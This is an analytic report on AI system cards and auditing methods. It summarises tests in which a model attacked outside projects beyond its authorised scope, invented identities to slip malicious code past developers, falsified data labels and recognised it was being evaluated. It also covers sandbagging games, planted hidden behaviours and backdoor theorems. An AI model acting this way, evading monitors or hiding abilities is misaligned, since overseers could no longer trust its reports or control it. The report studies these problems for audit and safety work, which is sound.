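A larger problem is that all four tests concern the design of novel biological parts. None measures creative ideation, which OpenAI names as another important obstacle, or the ability to complete the full engineering process without people, which its threshold includes. OpenAI's explanation of why Astra is not Critical relies only on these four scores.

SecureBio found that both versions of Astra it examined were the first models in its tests to generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. Astra also reproduced published biological AI models to 83 per cent of their original performance, compared with 69 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's assembly test, at 0.528 and 0.529. The two organisations may have measured different skills. OpenAI reports both sets of results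 but does not explain how much weight it gave to SecureBio's.

One test that OpenAI is retiring shows that a low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and scored zero. Exactly one candidate was correct each time, but OpenAI had not told the model this. Someone who knew it and guessed would have been right a fifth of the time. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software. OpenAI could discover this only by reading transcripts, which outsiders don't have.

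The table sets out how far a reader can check the two findings that matter most.

| Step | Opus 5.5 is not CB-2 | Astra is not Critical in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the threshold | Public | Public |
| Test records | Non-public: transcripts and experts' assessments | Non-public: transcripts and most of the data |
| Choice of cut-off | Trust: Anthropic judges which weaknesses are disqualifying | Trust: OpenAI sets preliminary numbers |
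| Comparison with the cut-off | Trust: it depends on the same judgement | Public: OpenAI prints both numbers |
| Whether the tests cover the threat | Trust | Trust |

### A finding of danger needs different evidence

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about hacking and rated Astra Critical. One real success is strong evidence that a model has an ability, while even many failures leave some doubt that it lacks one. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave no technical advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

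The benchmark results are less persuasive. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of known browser flaws, even with the least reasoning effort, but OpenAI warns that the model may have benefited from seeing old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it remembered. The perfect score alone therefore does not show how much Astra relied on recall rather than skill at exploiting flaws. To address this, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

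Irregular, a security company, separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is some evidence against Astra meeting the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts saw Astra defeat hardened targets, but they describe only two. OpenAI had to judge whether two successes, together with the benchmark scores, amount to "many", and it again chose the more cautious answer.

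### What UK AISI and Apollo Research found

Two outside organisations tested how Astra behaves, as well as what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. In some runs it invented identities to win developers' trust and get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

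The overview in OpenAI's card describes Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". In the company's own test, which planted tempting but forbidden targets inside hacking exercises, Astra attacked none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4 per cent of cases. The overview doesn't mention that UK AISI, an outside tester, found Astra leaving its authorised scope in about one run in eight. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's claim is about improvement over Sol and the published summary of UK AISI's test includes no figure for Sol.

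It is unclear how to interpret that rate, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. UK AISI was running further experiments on this question, and found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

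A second set of UK AISI tests concerned monitoring. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like more often than Sol, in 93 per cent of samples compared with 48 per cent. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so. UK AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

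Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days in total to test the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, a near-final version of Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, 41 per cent of Astra's samples at one high setting of reasoning effort, and about half at the highest, included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour poor evidence in either direction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this caveat, since the low rates alone would have made better publicity. Six days after the release, the company also expanded its own discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

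### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covers an earlier Anthropic card and comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. A main concern of the researchers was also that summaries were more reassuring than the results below them. They compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, which were offline at the time because of a US export-control order.

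The researchers found that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify its contents. Nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depended on the company's internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface did not offer.

They also concluded that the card understated how far safety had declined in some respects. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and handling of self-harm risks had both become less effective. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but the researchers thought it had done so with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest sign that the company presented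 the model as better than the evidence showed.

Two of the criticisms were specific to Anthropic. It had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It had also added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. Such a safeguard is a serious problem for auditors, who might mistake deliberately reduced performance for inability. It appears to be the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic later changed to send the affected requests to an Opus model instead. Anthropic revised the card to match.

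Although Simula complained that Anthropic disclosed less about contamination than it used to, it credited the company with still giving more information than OpenAI or Google on contamination and on how its models compared with competitors'. Simula also found similar problems with reproducibility across the industry, and comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Comparing documents can show what a company chose to emphasise and what it stopped reporting, but not whether a score is wrong. "Seven times more likely" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent. Readers can more easily check the complaint about headlines, and on that the September cards are mixed. In its executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic discloses that in tests of agents without the extra safeguards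 it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. OpenAI put Astra's reduced monitorability in its opening overview, but left UK AISI's hacking result for the body of the card.

### Why developers withhold detail

Both companies have reasons for leaving things out, some better than others. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system that Astra attacked, or explain how the attacks worked, because other systems might still have the same flaws. This is a strong reason until the affected software is fixed, after which most of the danger in naming it is gone. The maintainers also received reports of the flaws, so they could confirm the findings without OpenAI publishing anything.

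OpenAI has kept its questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge unpublished so that models are less likely to have learned the answers in training. Publishing a few sample questions, as STREAM asks, would let readers judge the rest while weakening the test only slightly.

The descriptions of how an attack might unfold are the most sensitive material. OpenAI tested its safeguards with three detailed scenarios for known biological threats, which it had built around different pathogens and types of attacker. It withholds these scenarios as information hazards, meaning they could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's leadership also relied on an internal safeguards report when it approved the release. The public card likewise only summarises this report, which contains details useful to attackers.

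Publishing the scenarios would be irresponsible, but outsiders can still scrutinize them. OpenAI shared them with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation, but its account of the scenarios does not name those parties or report what they concluded. When a developer withholds hazardous details, STREAM calls for a published statement from an independent body, which is missing here. A signed statement of a page or two would give readers more to rely on than the company's word.

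## Documenting the conditions under which a dangerous function is available

A statement such as "the model helps people evade biosecurity screening" is incomplete, because the same model may help one person and refuse another. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing several variants of the model, all built on one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), with requests for help evading screening. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. An early variant without the outer layer of classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

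If OpenAI had published only the production result, it would have described the product correctly, but readers could not have known that the classifiers provided nearly all the protection, or that little would have stopped a customer without them from using the dangerous function. A result like this is useful only if the developer also records the conditions under which the function is available.

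### Version, further training and tools

A helpful-only model, an early snapshot and the released product can all have the same name. SecureBio also examined an unreleased "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had neither refusal training nor classifiers for biology. Its scores are evidence of the model's knowledge, while the production variant's scores are evidence of what a customer gets. Developers also sometimes mislabel versions. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the system card. The two models have different safeguards, so the original labels attached the scores to the wrong configuration.

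Further training can change what a model can do and what it refuses. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, by training GPT-5.5 on more biology data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score on a private test of laboratory work rose from 55.8 to 63.2 per cent. OpenAI also trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If customers can train a model themselves, the record should include that fact and whether the developer tested how this training affects refusals.

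A model that can act through tools poses a different risk from one that can only write text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a model with a web browser, connections to services such as Google Drive, and a terminal with limited network access. OpenAI treated the model as having High biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The limit on network access is itself a condition, because a model with unrestricted network access in its terminal would be a different system and need its own tests.

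Poor tools can also make a model look weaker than it is. To help decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company gave participants 16 hours to work on difficult research problems with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes at least partly to the product and its tools. An auditor would want to fix those problems and repeat part of the exercise before treating the low feasibility scores as a limit of the model.

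### Reasoning effort, safeguards and place of use

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation they use before answering. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest settings in use, because these account for most usage, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is reasonable, but these tests don't measure how reliably the model refuses harmful requests at maximum effort, the setting used to measure its capabilities.

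A model can also use more computation by running several lines of reasoning in parallel, which is how GPT-5.5 Pro differs from GPT-5.5. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk. An auditor could check that judgement by running a few of the tests OpenAI skipped on Pro. The highest setting is also not always the most capable. Anthropic reported in its June corrections that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at the "high" setting, not "max".

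The record should give results for each layer of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that, without the safeguards on OpenAI's developer interface, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio also notes that the best models on its refusal test turn down more than 90 per cent of high-risk requests by combining trained refusals with outer safeguards. A combined figure is enough for a customer, but an auditor also needs to know how much protection would remain if one layer failed or the developer switched it off for a particular user.

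Employees often use a model before the public does, and under different controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates three stages, with sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. A record that covers only the public product would omit the employees and automated agents that may run the same weights with fewer restrictions.

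The developer either chose each of these conditions or could look it up. A model might also have a hidden trigger that its developer doesn't know about, and nobody can document it until someone finds it.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's paired models differ mainly in user permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model, as was the case for version 5.1. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for access to Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

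The arrangement began with Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a Mythos model so disruptive that it limited access to a handful of organisations. The case for a public release therefore depended on the new safeguards, not on any finding that the model had become less dangerous.

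According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most Claude applications Opus 4.8 answers requests flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards, and Opus 5 answers those flagged by the biology safeguards. Companies that reach Fable through the developer interface have to configure this fallback themselves. A person using "Fable" may therefore get answers from three different models, and an auditor has to test all three. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous version, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Testing only Fable's own answers would have missed all of them.

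Anthropic also states that it stores Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is preparing a system that will run this monitoring inside a customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, so Anthropic has no stored conversations from them to search for misuse afterwards. The product page does not give the number of these customers.

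For most tests, Anthropic gives Fable's scores with safeguards on and at the highest available effort. It labels the exceptions, so a reader can usually tell which configuration produced a number. Four rows of its table include a score for Mythos:

| Test | Fable 5.2, safeguards on | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% |
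| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% |

The only measured difference is 0.7 percentage points, on general scientific work. For the previous version, Anthropic published a difference of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes this to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the interference shrank. Both also measure how much the safeguards reduce performance on legitimate work. The drop in hacking ability from Mythos to Fable would be a far better measure of safety, but the table lacks the Fable score needed to calculate it.

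*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This figure is closer to what an auditor needs, but it covers only one technique and one version of the model. Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. To interpret the figure, an auditor would need to know how many attempts the test included, how varied they were, and after how many blocked requests Anthropic suspends an account.

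Anthropic also does not state on the product page how it decides which applicants to approve, or whether approval for security work loosens the biology safeguards too. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so there may be many more than two configurations.

### GPT-Rosalind and trust-based access

Anthropic relies heavily on checking what a person asks Fable, while OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models depend more on checking who is asking, which OpenAI calls trust-based access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, includes trust-based access among the safeguards. OpenAI had set out terms for it in the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. An audit of GPT-Rosalind-6 would have to use those terms as a baseline and establish whether any had changed.

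Under the June terms, an applicant needs a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies that non-government applicants are genuine businesses and runs compliance checks on them. Selected government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefence and public-health preparation. Approved customers must restrict the model to staff with a legitimate need, remove access when that need ends and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse and can narrow or revoke access.

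Unlike with its general models, OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 customers in real time. The company had trained the model to answer sophisticated questions but refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. These may differ only in the user's purpose, which the model often can't determine. If the model wrongly answered a malicious request, monitoring could detect the misuse only after the user had the answer. This may be sensible for a vetted laboratory, since false alarms would obstruct legitimate research, but it makes the vetting and the customer's own security much more important.

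In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every measure of biological and chemical risk except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or biological threats, and expected GPT-5.5 Pro, with roughly ten times the computing budget, to do better in some areas. On virology, approved customers therefore got a model that refused less often but was not more skilled. The main reason for restricting access was the fewer refusals, which capability scores do not measure.

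The safeguards section of the June card has no comparable measurements. OpenAI did not report how often the model refused malicious requests, how many applicants it had rejected, or how quickly its monitors detected misuse. It disclosed that the review process depends on the customer's configuration and on what OpenAI can see, so monitoring may be much stronger for some customers than for others. OpenAI also did not state anywhere in the card whether customers could train the model further.

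The group of eligible users grew during 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners. According to a September update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide could apply and would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for university laboratories. An organisation that OpenAI approved for one model may therefore already have a more capable one, so an auditor should check when OpenAI last reviewed each customer and for which model.

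The October addendum also covers a different set of biological tests. OpenAI dropped a DNA-design test and the protein-binding test it later found to be flawed, and added the four tests it had used to assess whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical. To find out how much more dangerous GPT-Rosalind-6 was than its predecessor, an auditor would have to run both models on the same tests.

### A sample record

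A record for one dangerous function could fit on a page. The example below covers finding and exploiting software flaws with Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The evidence on the model version comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and the other evidence and the limits come from its product page. The checks are suggestions.

| Condition | Evidence | Limit claimed | Check an auditor could run |
|---|---|---|---|
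| Model version | Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model | None: both have the ability | Confirm from deployment records that both products load the same weights |
| Ability | Mythos finds 89.6% of known flaws in one test | None | Repeat a sample of tasks and read the transcripts |
| Tools and time | Anthropic refers readers to the system card | None on the page | Repeat failed tasks with specialist tools and more time |
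| Reasoning effort | Highest available unless noted | None | Compare both success and refusals at several settings |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.8 answers many flagged requests | Fable's performance in cybersecurity is blocked or limited | Give Fable the tasks that Mythos completed and count how many it or Opus 4.8 completes |
| User permissions | Security teams apply for verification | Only approved teams get adjusted safeguards | Review a random sample of approvals, and test whether former customers still have access |
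| Monitoring | 30-day storage by default, with exceptions | Anthropic monitors Fable use for safety | List the exceptions, then stage harmless test incidents and time the response |
| Further training | Not given | None | Ask who can train the model, and test refusals afterwards |
| Internal use | Not given | None | List the staff and agents that can run it without classifiers |

The check on safeguards would be the most informative, because it would supply the missing comparison between Fable and Mythos. It would also require fairly little work, since the tasks and the Mythos results already exist. Each entry needs a date as well, because a developer can change any of these conditions after release.

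A gap in the evidence column shows readers where evidence is missing, which is hard to notice in a 200-page document. The gap doesn't mean that a risk exists, since Anthropic may, for example, prohibit further training altogether.

### Would a public record help attackers?

A completed record could help an attacker choose a target. If it named the organisations approved for Mythos, their accounts would become more attractive to steal. Publishing a list of topics on which a classifier often fails would be even worse. These dangers come from a few details. An attacker gains very little from learning the date of a test, the effort setting or the number of approved customers.

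Secrecy would also do little to protect some of the other entries, because users can discover them. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after the export ban, many users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Attackers could do the same work and would have a stronger motive to do it.

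Developers can give the sensitive entries only to auditors, as STREAM allows for hazardous test details. A delay can sometimes make even a sensitive finding safe to publish, as happened with SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. By the time it published its account of the missing refusals on 2 December, about two weeks after the public release, OpenAI had already fixed the weakness.

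Private disclosure has three drawbacks. An auditor who holds a list of weaknesses becomes a target for thieves, a developer might label a result sensitive when it is only embarrassing, and readers have to trust an auditor's judgement about evidence they can't see. A developer can reduce the last two problems by listing every field in the public record and marking those whose contents it has withheld. The entry for a classifier might read: "Failure rate by topic withheld; the auditor examined 2,000 attempts and found the overall rate below the stated limit of 1 per cent." This entry shows readers what the limit was, who checked it and how thoroughly, while giving attackers almost no useful information.

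## Tests in which auditors search for planted hidden behaviour

A trigger, such as a particular phrase or situation, might make a model misbehave or hide an ability without its developer knowing. This could happen because someone tampered with the model's training or because the training had an effect that nobody intended. An auditor has to look for such behaviour without knowing what it is or whether it exists.

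It is hard to tell how good auditors are at finding hidden behaviour, because when they find nothing in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used during training (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an API. Goyal, Cen and Ho cite this test in presenting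 their own experiments on how access, data and computing power affect an audit, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

Only one team worked through the API, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. Training data is also likely to be more revealing in a game than in a real audit, because the researchers used it to plant the behaviour. The game did not include a model without planted behaviour, so it could not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

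### The UK AISI sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added benign models to the test. A red team of three or four people, most of them at UK AISI, trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring lower than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the ability was there, since each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it. Researchers had already used such password-locked models to study whether training could recover a hidden ability. The other three models were benign, but two of these had odd habits that might look suspicious.

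A blue team of similar size received the models' weights, their test transcripts and a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to each benign model. This rule probably led the team to exaggerate some of its estimates.

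| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar, a sandbagger, as "the only model that should be deployed".

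The team could not identify Cedar by reading transcripts, because its mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Trying different prompts also misled the team, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did. Perhaps the most instructive error was the team's misjudgment of Yew, which was a copy of the honest comparison model apart from the padding. The team expected a larger model to do better and so mistook ordinary incompetence for concealment.

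The team also used probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. Across many tests, Cedar's scores were more consistently high than any other model's. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team found no way to correct for this. So it did not trust the probes enough to use their evidence about Cedar in the first phase, even though that evidence was correct.

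Training was the most effective method. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the team changed its mind about the model. The team ran out of time to do the same with the hacking exercises, so it failed to identify Oak as sandbagging. When the researchers tried this after the game, Oak's score on those exercises rose by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the gain from training may overstate how much a model was hiding. Training also raised the benign Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

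If an auditor only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, removing any sandbagging may be enough, even if nobody can tell whether the model was doing it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that correct demonstrations are hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks. Many of the tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities are messy and open-ended.

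Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates because they had one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore to full capability than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal. But a model that sandbags this way might have to reason about its plan, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning.

Auditors cannot reliably detect sandbagging by asking a model whether it sandbags. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports asking ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, wrongly incriminated itself on three, and a smaller Llama model did so on six.

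### AuditBench

Games with human teams are slow, and people can't replay one once they know the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which produced 56 models.

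The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
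| A second model sets up many conversations, in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many first words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last method did harm because the targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort investigating those faults. The averages also hide large differences between targets that the researchers had trained in different ways. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that tested its auditing tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident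 in them.

One planted behaviour had the kind of hidden condition that a developer might leave out of its documents. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this clue. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors can therefore sometimes learn an unknown condition from the model itself.

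The investigator often failed to use its tools or to act on what they showed. When it had to write its own openings for the target to continue, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. With a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, an analysis of activations pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

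Black-box methods did well in AuditBench and badly in the UK AISI game, probably because flattery or political bias is visible in what a model writes, whereas a sandbagged answer looks like any other wrong answer. Some of AuditBench's black-box tools also require more access than an ordinary chat window provides, so an auditor would need the developer's help to use them.

The success rates are not estimates of how often real audits would succeed. Allowing ten guesses is generous, and the tests included no models without planted behaviours that could be wrongly flagged. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model available at the end of 2026, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same tools.

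*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that relies on how a model responds to further training on examples of a suspected behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must guess what kind of behaviour to look for. The researchers have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

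### The arithmetic of rare triggers

In many audits, auditors run a large number of tests and find nothing wrong. The rarer a hidden behaviour might be, the less this result proves. If the behaviour appears with probability *p* each time someone uses the model, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The highest *p* still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An auditor who never sees the behaviour in 1,000 tests can conclude that it appears in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of uses. The same calculation gives the limit of about 6 per cent for the invented Heron model's 50 attempts.

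For a behaviour that appears once in a million uses, the numbers are discouraging:

| Tests | Chance that all of them miss it | Upper limit on *p* after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a model shows a hidden behaviour once in every million requests, an auditor would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A product that handled 100 million requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

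The limit holds only if the tests are independent random samples of the requests the model will receive in use, and if the auditor recognises the behaviour when it appears. For example, a thousand clean coding tests put no limit on how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, and testing a thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test.

A secret trigger breaks the first assumption. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor who tries them at random has almost no chance of finding the right one. Someone who knows the string can trigger the behaviour every time, so for that person *p* is 1. Auditors can improve their chances by searching where they expect trouble, as red teams do, instead of sampling at random. But if such a search finds nothing, the 3/*n* limit doesn't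 apply, because the tests no longer resemble ordinary use.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change what a model does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate when the bank tests it on a sample of typical customers. The company then tells applicants, for a fee, how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the bank always approves the loan.

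Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems about whether the bank could find out. The first assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.) Anyone with the key can change the model's output by slightly altering any input. Without the key, a person can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help in making new ones.

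The second theorem concerns auditors with white-box access. It covers one training method, Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If an input consists of *d* numbers, the trainer can choose any ε above zero and build a backdoor that works by changing about *d*^ε of them. For example, when *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, the backdoor works by changing about ten numbers.

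The first theorem matters most for audits because it means that black-box testing alone cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a malicious developer or supplier, however many tests the auditor runs. An auditor can truthfully report only that particular methods found no backdoor.

The theorems do not show that any real model has a backdoor, or that auditors can't find the kinds that people usually plant. They also don't apply to accidental bad behaviour, which nobody designed to resist detection. The first construction is not designed to hide its mechanism from someone who reads the weights. The second covers networks far simpler than a language model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that neural networks normally undergo.

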